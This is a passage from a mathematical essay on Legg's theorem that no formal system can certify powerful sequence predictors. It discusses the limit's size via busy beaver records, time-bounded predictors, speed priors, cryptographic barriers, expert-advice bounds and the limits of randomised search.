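A progression with a natural, short description raises the ceiling on the limit very little. Suppose a logician adds a consistency statement to F, then another for the enlarged system, and continues a million times. A short routine can generate all million new axioms from the number of repetitions, which takes about 30 bits to specify, so the ceiling rises by the length of the routine plus about 30 bits. Each new consistency statement is unprovable in the system before it, but together they contain almost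 none of the information needed to determine h for a large n.

### A finite list that contains a strong predictor

F cannot certify any particular predictor above the limit, but it can prove that one of a finite number of programs belongs to P_n. The number h lies between 0 and 2^(n+1) − 1, so among 2^(n+1) copies of the predictor built around h, each containing a different possible value, one has the correct value. For n = 2 there are eight copies, and on the machine with seven programs the copy containing 3 belongs to P_2.

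Peano arithmetic proves that h has one of the 2^(n+1) values, and that whichever value is correct gives a member of P_n. It therefore proves, for every n, that at least one program on the list belongs to P_n. But when n is above the limit, F contains no proof that any particular program on the list belongs to P_n. This is possible because in ordinary logic a proof of "A or B" need not include a proof of either.

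The same thing happens with complex strings. According to the *Lecture Notes*, almost all 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000, yet ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does not prove this of any of them. There are 2^6000 such strings but fewer than 2^5001 programs of at most 5,000 bits, so at most one string in 2^999 can have a complexity of 5,000 or less.

Tossing a coin 6,000 times will almost certainly produce a complex string. Random choice is much less help in finding a predictor. When n is large, a predictor chosen at random from the list will almost certainly fail because its built-in number will be too high or much too low.

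No calculation can replace the random choice either, for the same reason that no program can calculate h for every n. The lower bound also rules out any general method of combining the programs on the list into a single predictor in P_n.

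## How large the limit is

Legg writes that for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, the limit m would be "in the order of 1000". He gives no calculation, but his proof shows what goes into one. The search for a certified predictor must fail once n exceeds the combined length of these parts:

- the instructions that list F's proofs, recognise a proof of p ∈ P_n and run the predictor p;
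- the instructions that flip a predictor's guesses, which set the constant c in the lower bound;
- the number n itself, for which Legg's coding takes at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits.

The first two lengths do not change with n. Suppose they total 950 bits. Then F cannot certify any predictor in P_n when

n > 950 + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1.

The right-hand side is about 967.5 for both n = 967 and n = 968, so the inequality fails at 967 and holds from 968 onwards. This gives m = 967, though strictly this is only an upper bound, which a shorter search program would lower.

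Writing n takes only about 17 bits here, so the fixed parts account for almost all of the limit. For a limit of 1000, they would have to fit into about 980 bits, or some 120 characters of ordinary text, which is very little room for the axioms of set theory, a proof checker and a definition of P_n.

### Counting the bits in real programs

Chaitin worked out constants of this kind in the 1990s by writing the programs in his own versions of the programming language LISP. He called a LISP expression elegant if no shorter expression has the same value. If a program of N characters lists the theorems of a formal system, the system cannot prove that an expression is elegant when the expression is more than a few hundred characters longer than N. Those few hundred characters are the length of the search instructions. The result does not determine N, which is likely to be the larger part of the limit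 for set theory.

Turing machines are a better guide to N, specifically those for which ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot settle whether they halt. A Turing machine moves along a tape and rewrites the symbols on it, here 0s and 1s, according to a finite table of states. The usual machine of this kind lists the proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove that it does.

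BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by the people who study small Turing machines, lists the successive records. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) gives a rule for converting states into bits. Each state needs one instruction for each of the two symbols. An instruction takes 1 bit for the symbol to write, 1 bit for the direction to move, and enough bits to specify the next state or a halt. A machine with 215 states has 216 options for that last part, which requires 8 bits, so the whole table takes 215 × 2 × 10 = 4,300 bits.

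| Date | Discoverer | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | 7,910 | 237,300 |
| May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 1,919 | 49,894 |
| May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 748 | 17,952 |
| July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | 643 | 15,432 |
| August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | 432 | 9,504 |
| 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | 254 | 5,080 |
| 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | 215 | 4,300 |

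The first machine tests a combinatorial statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published a proof that it is independent of set theory. Aaronson reported in *Three announcements* that O'Rear avoided this problem by searching directly for contradictions in a system equivalent to ZFC. The record halved in October 2026, when several people used AI systems to shrink the machines and check the results formally. The 254-state and 215-state machines come with proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), a program that checks every step of a proof. Most earlier entries have no such check.

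Legg's search program would be longer than the 215-state machine if someone wrote it in the same way. The machine only has to recognise one fixed contradiction. Legg's program has to recognise statements of the form p ∈ P_n, which requires a definition of a universal machine in the language of set theory, and then run the predictor it finds. So if programs are Turing machine tables, the ceiling anyone could now justify for ZFC is above 4,300.

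But Turing machine tables are a wasteful way to write programs. Tromp compares them with binary lambda calculus, a language in which every program consists of functions applied to other functions, written as a string of bits, using the shortest known programs that reach certain enormous numbers. Exceeding Graham's number, an upper bound from combinatorics, takes 49 bits in lambda calculus and 168 bits as a Turing machine. The figures are 111 and 816 bits for the growth rate of Goodstein's function, and 1,850 and 24,360 bits for Loader's number. If the ZFC search shrank by a factor of 7 to 13, as the last two programs did, it would take roughly 330 to 590 bits. But people have optimised the ZFC machine far more heavily than the Turing machine for Loader's number, so the real saving may be much smaller.

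Nobody appears to have published a ZFC search in binary lambda calculus. The closest thing is the program for Loader's number, which works through the expressions of the calculus of constructions, a formal system whose expressions serve as proofs. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* now gives its length as 1,797 bits. Legg's program would also need an interpreter to run the predictor, and Justine (2022) lists one at 232 bits. Unpacking the number n would take up to another 139 bits, according to a bound in Tromp's notes on the language.

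Legg's figure is therefore the right order of magnitude if the programming language is compact, although a limit of 2,000 or 3,000 bits is as plausible as one of 1,000. The difference hardly matters for his purpose, which is to show that the bound is "not so large as to be vacuous", since even 10,000 bits is only 1,250 characters, less than a page of text.

### How far people can sort programs today

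A ceiling of 1,000 does not mean that anyone could certify a predictor for n = 900. The predictor in Legg's existence proof needs h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. The direct way to establish h is to determine separately whether each program prints forever. This includes finding out which slightly shorter programs halt, because if we change a program to hide its output and print a 0 after each step, the new program prints forever exactly when the original never halts.

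Researchers have been settling which small programs halt since 1962, when the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, if it starts on a tape of 0s and does eventually halt. Anyone who knows S(n) can settle every n-state machine by running it for that many steps, because a machine that is still going will never stop. (The n in S(n) counts states, whereas the n in P_n counts bits.)

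The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had established the fourth value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. A group of mostly amateur researchers who worked together online proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which checks 181,385,789 machines and settles nearly all of them with general-purpose programs that recognise particular kinds of endless behaviour. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of these runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it falls into a repeating pattern, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by running it one step at a time.

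By Tromp's rule, a five-state machine takes 50 bits. With six states, or 60 bits, the problem runs into number theory. In June 2024 the group identified a six-state machine now called Antihydra, whose behaviour reduces to simple arithmetic on two numbers. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give the rules, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 upwards:

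- (a, 2b) becomes (a + 2, 3b + 2);
- (a + 1, 2b + 1) becomes (a, 3b + 3);
- (0, 2b + 1) makes the machine halt.

The machine reaches (0, 4) after 11 steps and continues with (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and (7, 56). The first number goes up by 2 when the second is even and down by 1 when the second is odd. Antihydra halts only if the second number is odd when the first has fallen to 0. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the first number rises by an average of ½ each time and soon becomes too large to fall back to 0. So Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it. The rules resemble those of the Collatz problem, which asks whether every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.

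Experiment gives similar evidence for another six-state machine, Space Needle, which halts only if a certain sequence of numbers reaches a power of 2. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026) reports that a calculation in September 2026 extended this sequence to 100 million terms and found no power of 2.

AI systems have sped up the work on six-state machines. The number of undecided machines, with equivalent ones counted once, fell from 1,326 at the end of 2025 to 608 on 30 October 2026, according to lists collected by BusyBeaverWiki. More effort of the same kind may not be enough to decide some machines. Dos Santos and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, used the company's Gemini models to analyse eleven machines that had no documented analysis. The system found arithmetic rules for each machine and proved them correct in Lean, another proof-checking language. The rules turn the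 question of whether each machine halts into a question about numbers, but the work did not answer that question for any of the eleven.

In binary lambda calculus, the analogue of the busy beaver value is the size of the largest final result that a program of a given length can produce. The greatest length for which this value is known is 41 bits, a case BusyBeaverWiki lists as solved on 7 August 2026. The smallest lambda program its contributors have linked to a hard mathematical problem has 74 bits. These results concern halting, which is generally easier to settle than printing forever, so they probably overstate how far anyone could get with h. The direct method thus reaches about 40 or 50 bits, while the proof of Legg's theorem rules nothing out until n is at least in the hundreds.

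The true limit may lie well inside that gap. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the first busy beaver value that set theory cannot prove is between the sixth and the 215th. Blanchard and colleagues report Aaronson's conjecture that standard set theory cannot prove the value of S(20), and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that of S(10). A 20-state machine takes only 280 bits to describe, and a 10-state machine takes 120. Aaronson has little direct evidence, although small machines can express hard questions. A 25-state machine halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A 15-state machine does the same for a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Neither machine shows that set theory is too weak to settle the conjecture it encodes, and Dos Santos and colleagues call any link between the six-state machines and unprovability in set theory speculative.

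### Whether the number measures anything

Chaitin read the constant L in his theorem as a measure of the information in a set of axioms. Raatikainen objected that the value of L is an accident of how one codes programs. Michiel van Lambalgen, in a 1989 article on algorithmic information theory, and Torkel Franzén, in his 2005 book *Gödel's Theorem*, also denied that L measures the strength of a theory.

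Two invented machines show how much the choice of coding can change Legg's limit. The first is a universal machine with two added commands of 2 bits each. The command 00, followed by n, runs Legg's search through ZFC and then runs the predictor it finds. The command 01, followed by a predictor, prints the opposite of each of that predictor's guesses. Every other program starts with a 1 and otherwise works as before. The fixed parts of the calculation total 4 bits on this machine, and the same inequality shows that ZFC cannot prove that any particular predictor is in P_n for n above 12.

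On a machine where every program must begin with a million 0s, no shorter program prints anything, so C_n is empty for every n below a million. Every predictor then belongs to P_n because it has no sequence to fail on, and ZFC can easily prove this of "always guess 0". The limit on this machine is therefore at least 999,999, even though ZFC has the same axioms and theorems in both cases.

Both machines are arguably rigged, and Legg spoke only of reasonable choices, but there is no definition of a reasonable machine. Tromp, who faces the same problem in comparing languages, says that what counts as not cheating "cannot be formalized, only recognized after the fact". Even between the two languages he compares, which he considers equally free of cheating, the lengths of the known programs differ by a factor of up to 13.

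Machines that were not rigged also support the objection about strength. In February 2026 Matthew House adapted Wade's 432-state machine to two other theories. The version for Peano arithmetic has 372 states, and the version for ZFC with an added axiom about very large infinite sets has 493. The three theories differ enormously in what they can prove, since each of the stronger ones proves the consistency of the weaker ones, yet each step up adds only about 60 states. The sizes also don't reliably show which theory is stronger. Reshetnikov's 215-state machine for set theory is smaller than House's machine for Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic cannot settle whether it halts either. All of these figures are upper bounds that better programming could lower, so they cannot show how the true limits compare.

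In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen tried to repair Chaitin's related rule that a theory's theorems are no more complex than the theory itself. They measured a theorem by its complexity minus its length, and proved that for a sound theory of the usual kind this difference has an upper bound across all its theorems. This handles the counterexample x = x. If x is a random number of a million bits, the theorem has a complexity of about a million bits and a length of about two million, so the difference is about minus one million. But the measure does not show which statements a theory can prove, because a sentence and its negation differ by one symbol and so have almost the same value, even when the theory proves one and refutes the other. The bound also still depends on the coding.

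The dispute affects Legg's figure of 1000 and any attempt to rank theories by their limits. A limit exists either way, because the proof works for every universal machine. Suppose that each of two machines can run the other's programs with an interpreter of d bits, and that F can prove that the interpreters work. Every sequence in C_n on one machine is then in C_(n+d) on the other, so a certificate for n + d on the second machine yields a certificate for n on the first. The two limits therefore differ by at most d. If the interpreters are 2,000 bits long, this bound still allows a difference of twice Legg's estimate.

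## The sequences responsible, and what can still be proved

A member of P_n must be long because it has to learn every sequence in C_n. Legg proved that some individual sequences also require a long predictor. This doesn't follow from the first result, since each sequence in C_n could have had its own short predictor. He also proved that every sequence requiring a long predictor is extraordinarily slow to compute. If we leave out the slowest sequences, a formal system can prove a great deal about predictors.

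### Sequences that no short predictor learns

For every n, there is a computable sequence of complexity only slightly above n that no predictor shorter than n bits learns. To construct one, Legg starts with a predictor that copies whichever short predictor has done best so far. Its code includes the number of programs shorter than n bits that are predictors. After k bits of data, it runs all programs shorter than n bits on all strings of up to k bits, until that many of them have halted on every string. It then outputs the guess of whichever of these has made the fewest errors on the data.

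The sequence consists of the opposite of each of these guesses. Once k is large enough, the candidates are exactly the short predictors, and at every step the one with the fewest errors makes another error. There are only finitely many of them, so the lowest error count grows without limit, and every short predictor makes infinitely many errors. The program for the sequence is about n bits long, most of which encode the built-in number.

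A short predictor can copy a repeating block of coin tosses from the data. Legg concludes that a successful predictor of a hard sequence must contain information it could not get by observing the sequence.

### One short predictor for all the faster sequences

A sequence of this kind cannot be quick to compute. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n from some point on. After n bits of data, it makes its next guess as follows:

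1. Run every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. Keep the programs that have printed at least n + 1 symbols and whose first n symbols match the data.
3. Guess the next symbol of the first program kept, taking shorter programs first and programs of equal length in alphabetical order. If there is none, make a fixed guess.

Every run has a time limit, so the predictor always halts, even if a program it runs would otherwise never finish. It therefore doesn't need a built-in count like h.

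The predictor eventually stops making errors. Let q be the first program in the order that prints the sequence fast enough. From some n onwards, q always passes step 2. Only finitely many programs come before q. Those that print a wrong symbol drop out when the data reach that symbol, and those that stop printing drop out soon after their last symbol. Any that remain print the same sequence as q but are sometimes too slow. The predictor may switch between them and q forever, but they all give the same next symbol.

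The invented machine with seven programs shows how this predictor differs from the one built around h. Suppose the machine has no programs longer than these seven, the data are again 1111…, and the fixed guess is 0. Program 11 takes 100 steps per symbol, so it needs 1,000 steps to print ten symbols. The time limit first allows this at the tenth guess, when it reaches 2^10 = 1,024 steps. The predictor gets the first nine guesses wrong and all later ones right, without being given the number of programs that print forever.

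In the thesis, Legg notes that any growing computable function, such as 2^(2^n), could replace the bound 2^n. The predictor calculates the bound for n + 1 and runs each program for that many steps. The predictor's length increases only by the length of the program that calculates the bound.

Computing a sequence that only long predictors can learn must therefore exceed every time bound that has a short description. One such bound, 2^(2^n), already allows about 10^308 steps for the tenth symbol. Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute", which is true of the whole sequence but not necessarily of its beginning. A program that must exceed the bound infinitely often might still print the first trillion symbols quickly, and a short predictor might do well on all of them.

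### What a formal system can prove about these predictors

Let p_t be the version of the predictor with time bound t. If F proves that the program for t halts on every input, it can also prove that p_t is a predictor, since p_t only calculates a number and runs finitely many programs for that many steps. An equally elementary argument shows that p_t eventually stops making errors on every sequence within the bound t, so F proves that p_t learns all of these sequences, however complex they are. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove that one short program learns every sequence that a billion-bit program prints in fewer than 2^(2^n) steps for the nth symbol.

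Far larger bounds are available. Peano arithmetic proves that the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, has a value for every input. With this function as its bound, a single predictor provably learns all primitive recursive sequences. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic does not prove that Goodstein's function has a value for every input, although set theory does.

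This is consistent with Legg's theorem, because p_t does not belong to P_n for n much above its own length. p_t fails on its opposite-bit sequence, which is about as complex as p_t and must therefore lie outside the bound.

For every n, though, some computable time bound t is large enough. C_n is finite, so we can choose one program for each sequence in it and let t(k) be one more than the largest number of steps that any of these programs takes to print k symbols. Then p_t is in P_n. By the lower bound on the length of powerful predictors, any program for such a t must be at least about n bits long. The information that F lacks is therefore how slowly a program of at most n bits can print a sequence.

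We can build a sequence that takes longer to compute than any time bound F can prove computable. To calculate a function T(n), we go through the first n proofs in F, pick out each program that one of them proves to halt on every input, run these programs on n, and take the largest result. If F is right about which programs halt, T is computable and eventually exceeds every bound that F can prove computable. The predictor p_T then learns every sequence that can be computed within any such bound. It does not learn its own opposite-bit sequence, so that sequence cannot be computed within any of them. If F takes 50,000 bits, the figure used earlier, the complexity of this sequence is only slightly more than 50,000 bits.

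### What each guess costs

The provable predictors require far too much computation to be practical. With the bound 2^n, the predictor runs nearly 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each, or about 2^(2n+2) steps per guess. After 100 bits of data, that is 6 × 10^60 steps, which would take a computer performing 10^18 steps per second more than 10^25 times the age of the universe. The same computer could make the guess after 30 bits in about five seconds, but each further bit quadruples the time.

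A programmer can reduce the computing time by making the predictor learn more slowly. Suppose that after n bits of data it runs only programs of at most log₂ n bits, each for about n² steps. There are fewer than 2n such programs, so a guess takes about 2n³ steps, or 2 × 10^18 after a million bits. This version still learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program prints within n² steps, and F can prove that too. But the definition of learning doesn't limit the delay, which can be very long. After a million bits the predictor has run only programs of up to 19 bits, and it first runs a 100-bit program after 2^100, or about 10^30, bits of data.

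For any sequence that a real process could generate, the obstacles are therefore the amounts of computation and data required, not unprovability, because even the bound 2^n allows far more time than any physical process has.

### When the predictor must be fast too

Legg noted in 2006 that a time limit on the sequences alone makes his problem "trivial", since the short predictor learns them all. A limit on the generating program's memory has the same effect, because it also limits computing time. He suggested that the only reasonable option might be to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and perhaps to ask how quickly a predictor learns, but he expected this to be much harder to analyse.

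The opposite-bit argument also applies when both the predictor and the program generating the sequence have time limits. If a predictor takes about n² steps to guess after n bits, a program can print the first n symbols of its opposite-bit sequence in about n³/3 steps, plus some overhead. In general, if a predictor learns every sequence that can be generated within some time bound, generating its opposite-bit sequence must sometimes take longer than that bound, so the predictor must be slower than the programs that generate the sequences it learns.

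*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) works out what this means for two computable relatives of Solomonoff's method. The version introduced in the paper divides Solomonoff's weight for a k-bit program, 2^(−k), by the program's running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's older version, published in 2002, amounts to dividing 2^(−2k) by the running time. On any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time (time limited by a fixed power of n), the number of errors either method makes grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For a 100-bit program that needs n³ steps, the bound for Schmidhuber's version is about 360 errors in the first million guesses, apart from a constant.

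Neither method runs in polynomial time on all data. If one did, a program could print its opposite-bit sequence in polynomial time. The method would then get every bit of that sequence wrong, contradicting the guarantee that it makes only logarithmically many errors. Schmidhuber's version does run in polynomial time on each polynomial-time sequence, but the time bound Filan and colleagues prove contains the factor 2^(2k). For a 100-bit program this factor is 1.6 × 10^60, so heavy computation is a problem here too, as it was for Legg's predictor. They also describe a method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which is always fast but requires the user to choose one polynomial in advance and has no guarantee for data that take longer to generate.

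Cryptography gives a reason to think that clever design cannot eliminate the need for heavy computation. A cipher can stretch a secret 256-bit key into billions of bits that look like coin tosses. The program that does this is short and fast, so Legg's predictor would eventually find it, but only after working through roughly 2^256 possible keys. If the cipher is secure, no efficient predictor without the key does noticeably better than chance.

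According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist exactly when efficient universal extrapolation is impossible. Extrapolation here means taking the beginning of a fast random program's output and producing a continuation with the right probabilities. Most modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also show that P is different from NP.

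According to a recent theorem, explained in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a time-limited form of Solomonoff's prediction method would run in polynomial time if computers could efficiently estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. Processing the whole history at once can take time exponential in the length of the program that generated the data. The new method therefore divides the history into blocks, gives candidate programs the earlier blocks as background information, and requires them to reproduce only the current block. This keeps the running time polynomial for most positions in the sequence.

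If secure cryptography exists, the condition fails. Goldberg and colleagues show that secure cryptography would also rule out much weaker abilities, including predicting typical efficiently computable functions slightly better than chance. They add that this is consistent with the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that current methods can learn all efficiently computable functions. Those methods may succeed because the data people care about do not resemble a cipher's output.

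By 2008 Legg had reached a similar view of where progress might come from. In the fifth chapter of his thesis he repeats that the strongest predictors are impossible to discover mathematically. But in the final chapter he writes that even a loose limit on how long the sequences take to compute would remove many of the theoretical difficulties. He thought the aim should be to efficiently predict sequences that take limited computation, although he did not know how best to define that class. A breakthrough might be more likely, he thought, if someone first discovered an elegant and very powerful algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequences. The sequences it predicted well would then suggest the right definition.

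The two chapters are compatible, because predicting "many kinds of sequences" is a weaker requirement than predicting every sequence in C_n. But the final chapter makes the strong form of the experimental claim much harder to defend. If an elegant algorithm of this kind may exist, the unprovability theorem gives no reason why a theorist could not find it.

### Guarantees when the truth is on the list

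Mathematicians can also prove guarantees for predictors that use a limited list of hypotheses. The simplest guarantee is for a predictor that uses Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis has a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each hypothesis also assigns probabilities to the possible next observations, and the predictor averages these probabilities by weight. After each observation, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

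Legg and colleagues state that if the true hypothesis is on the list with starting weight w, this method's expected total error over an infinite future is guaranteed to be at most ln(1/w). They measure the error of one prediction by taking the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities of each outcome, squaring the differences and adding them up. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the expected total is at most about 6.9. Predicting 50 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent gives an error of about 0.01, so on average the method can make at most about 680 errors of that size.

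The true hypothesis is one term in the average, with weight w. Whatever the data, the average therefore gives them at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. If we divide the true hypothesis's probability by the average's, the logarithm of the result is at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction, and the expected value of each term is at least as large as the error of that prediction, so the expected errors add up to at most ln(1/w).

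Filan and colleagues use a related bound on the number of wrong guesses. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, and the data involve chance, so even someone who knew the true hypothesis would make 10,000 wrong guesses on average. The Bayesian predictor would then make at most about 540 more on average.

What can be proved depends heavily on how the predictor uses the list. If it follows only the hypothesis with the highest current weight, Legg and colleagues give a bound of 21/w, which is 21,000 in the example instead of 6.9. They point out that the actual error is often much smaller.

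For a finite list of computable hypotheses, the averaging method is computable too, and its guarantee is an ordinary theorem. But no formal system can supply the premise that the truth is on the list, and Legg and colleagues warn that a Bayesian learner can behave very badly when it is not. Solomonoff's list avoids this danger for computable data because it contains every program, but including every program makes the method uncomputable.

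### Approximating Solomonoff's method

Solomonoff did not regard this as a serious drawback. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he compares the problem to finding a short route through many cities, where one can tell which of two routes is shorter without knowing how far the best route found so far is from the ideal. Approximations to his probabilities likewise improve with more computing, and he argues that practical work rarely needs a bound on the remaining error.

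*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) measures the gap between a predictor and the universal one by relative entropy, a standard average. However small this gap is, the total squared prediction error can grow in proportion to the gap times 2^K, where K is the complexity of the source of the data. For a gap of 0.001 and a complexity of 100 bits, that is about 10^27, up to a constant. The proof changes the predictor only on histories to which the universal method assigns very low probability. These changes hardly affect the average, but they affect the predictions every time if the source always produces those histories. This is a worst case, and a sensible approximation may do far better, but a small gap does not by itself guarantee accurate predictions.

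*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that anyone can make the universal method computable by stopping its calculations at a time limit. Raising that limit helps only slowly, since substantial further gains require running times that grow like the busy beaver numbers, faster than any computable function. The computable versions differ from the ideal because of the same slow programs that are behind Legg's theorem.

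Time limits also improve the guarantees for the ideal method. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider a learner that receives a series of items, such as film files, and must label each one as colour or black and white. The labelling rule may be simple even when the films are very complex, so a bound that depends on the complexity of all the data is useless. They instead bound the sum of the labels' error probabilities, each raised to a fixed power above 1. If a k-bit program computes the rule within a fixed computable time bound, this sum is at most polynomial in k, whatever the films are. For more general patterns, without the time bound, their best bound is exponential in k. The power must be above 1 because the plain sum of the error probabilities can grow without limit, even when the correct label is always 0.

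### Guarantees that assume nothing about the data

Prediction with expert advice does not assume that the truth is on the list. The list now contains prediction methods, and the guarantee compares the learner with whichever one turns out to be best. In an algorithm that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, each of N methods starts with weight 1. The learner follows the weighted majority, then halves the weight of every method that guessed wrong.

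Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the total weight belongs to methods that were wrong, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. After M wrong guesses it is at most N × (3/4)^M. A method that has made m errors still has weight 2^(−m), which cannot exceed the total. It follows that

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N).

If the best of 1,000 methods makes 100 errors, the learner makes at most 265. Another version penalizes errors less and picks a method at random in proportion to its weight. It does better over long periods: in a million guesses, its expected number of errors is at most about 1,860 more than the best of 1,000 methods makes, or fewer than two extra errors per thousand guesses.

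These bounds hold for every possible sequence, including the learner's own opposite-bit sequence. On that sequence the majority vote is always wrong, so M equals the number of guesses. The inequality implies that even the best method on the list gets at least about 41 per cent of the bits wrong in the long run. The theorem still holds when the learner fails completely, because it guarantees only that the learner will not do much worse than the methods chosen for the list.

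## Whether experiment can find what proof cannot

Legg's theorem rules out obtaining a powerful predictor by proving that a particular program is one. The experimental claim adds that people must instead find one by trying programs out. That advice is useful only if trial and error can succeed where proof fails, and the lower bound on the length of predictors is a reason to doubt that it can.

### A search is also a program

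Suppose a laboratory writes a program that takes n as input, generates candidate predictors, tests them against one another and prints the winner, without proving anything about them. If the program is 20,000 bits long, then for n = 1,000,000 the winner has a complexity of little more than 20,030 bits, because its guesses can be produced by running the search and then running the winner. If the flipping instructions take 300 bits, as before, every member of P_n has a complexity of more than 999,700 bits. So the winner is not in P_n, however many candidates the search tries and however long it tests them.

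The proof search in Legg's argument is one program of this kind. The lower bound does not depend on how a program chooses its output, so it also applies to a tournament, a simulation of evolution or the training of a neural network. A search can print a member of P_n only if its code and the data it reads together contain about n bits, and those bits must be the right ones, such as the digits of h.

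A laboratory might instead use one predictor until it makes too many errors and then switch to another. But if a program carries out this whole plan and always produces a guess, the program is itself a short predictor. It gets every bit wrong on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its guess.

### Tossing coins

This argument does not apply to a search that uses coin tosses, because its code no longer determines its output. It could guess h, with one chance in 2^(n+1) of being right.

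A cleverer randomised search can't do much better. Legg's papers do not contain this result, but it follows from the lower bound. Suppose a program takes n, tosses coins as often as it likes, and has a probability δ of printing a member of P_n. We can turn it into a predictor that tosses no coins by letting all the possible results of the tosses vote:

1. Call each series of tosses that makes the search print something a run, and give it a weight equal to its probability. Let W be the total weight of the runs that print a genuine predictor, one that halts on every string. Build into the voting program a number b that is less than W by at most δ/4. This takes about log₂(1/δ) + 2 bits.
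2. After k bits of data, explore the possible runs side by side and try out each printed program on all strings of at most k bits. Stop when the runs whose programs have halted on all these strings have a total weight of at least b.
3. Let those runs vote on the next bit. Halve a run's vote for every error its program has made on the data so far.

Step 2 always finishes, because the genuine predictors alone have a total weight above b. The vote is therefore a predictor.

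It also learns every sequence in C_n. As k grows, programs that hang on some string drop out, and the total weight of such programs still voting shrinks towards zero. Because b is so close to W, at least half of the successful runs, by weight, vote at every step from some point on. Each successful run makes finitely many errors on a given sequence in C_n, so together these runs keep more than some fixed positive amount of voting weight. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the voting weight was wrong, and almost all of that belongs to genuine predictors. Each wrong vote therefore removes at least a fixed amount from the genuine predictors' total weight, which starts at no more than 1, so the vote can be wrong only finitely many times.

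The vote is therefore in P_n, and it must be longer than n − c bits. It consists of the search program, fixed instructions, the number n and the digits of b. So log₂(1/δ) must be at least n, less the length of the search program and a few multiples of log₂ n. Equivalently,

δ ≤ C × n^d × 2^(−n),

where d is a small fixed number and C depends on the search program but not on n. If the search takes 20,000 bits and everything else apart from b takes 1,000, the chance of success for n = 1,000,000 is below 2^(−978,000). Running the search a trillion times would multiply that chance by at most 2^40, and nobody could tell which run had succeeded.

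In *Forbidden Information*, Levin proves a bound of nearly the same size for a problem about arithmetic. A universal program answers yes or no to some n-bit questions and runs forever on the rest. The task is to answer all the n-bit questions, agreeing with the program wherever it answers. Anyone with consistent axioms that settled every statement of arithmetic could do this. Either answer is acceptable where the program runs forever, so the task has many solutions, just as P_n has many members. Yet a randomised algorithm succeeds with probability at most about 2^(−n). Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare had shown in 1972 only that the probability tends to zero.

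Random choices can solve some problems that no ordinary program can, such as producing a complex string. Levin mentions another, which is completing a certain artificial theory. No program can list axioms that complete this theory consistently, but choosing one axiom at random from each of an endless list of pairs does so with a probability of 99 per cent. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, study problems at the other extreme. They call a problem deep if the chance of producing even the first n bits of a solution falls to zero at a rate that a program can bound. Completing Peano arithmetic and producing suitable finite sets of maximally complex strings are both deep problems, even though coin tosses easily produce one such string.

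Axioms chosen by coin tosses may still shorten the proofs of statements that are already provable. *Are random axioms useful?* (2011) raised this hope, and Bienvenu and colleagues found that the proofs may become much shorter, unless two classes of computational problem, NP and PSPACE, are the same.

### What a trial can show

Testing cannot show that a program belongs to P_n, because no finite trial can show that its errors have stopped for good. For example, a member of P_n altered to always guess 0 from the trillionth bit onwards fails on 1111…, but no trial of fewer than a trillion bits distinguishes it from the original.

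Trials seldom refute membership either. A predictor that has made a million errors on a sequence may make no more, and a program that has not produced its guess after a year may only be slow. A trial can refute membership in special cases, such as when a program returns to exactly the same internal state while working out a guess, since it will then repeat itself forever. Otherwise a trial can refute only more specific claims, such as the claim that a predictor makes no errors on a certain sequence after the first million bits.

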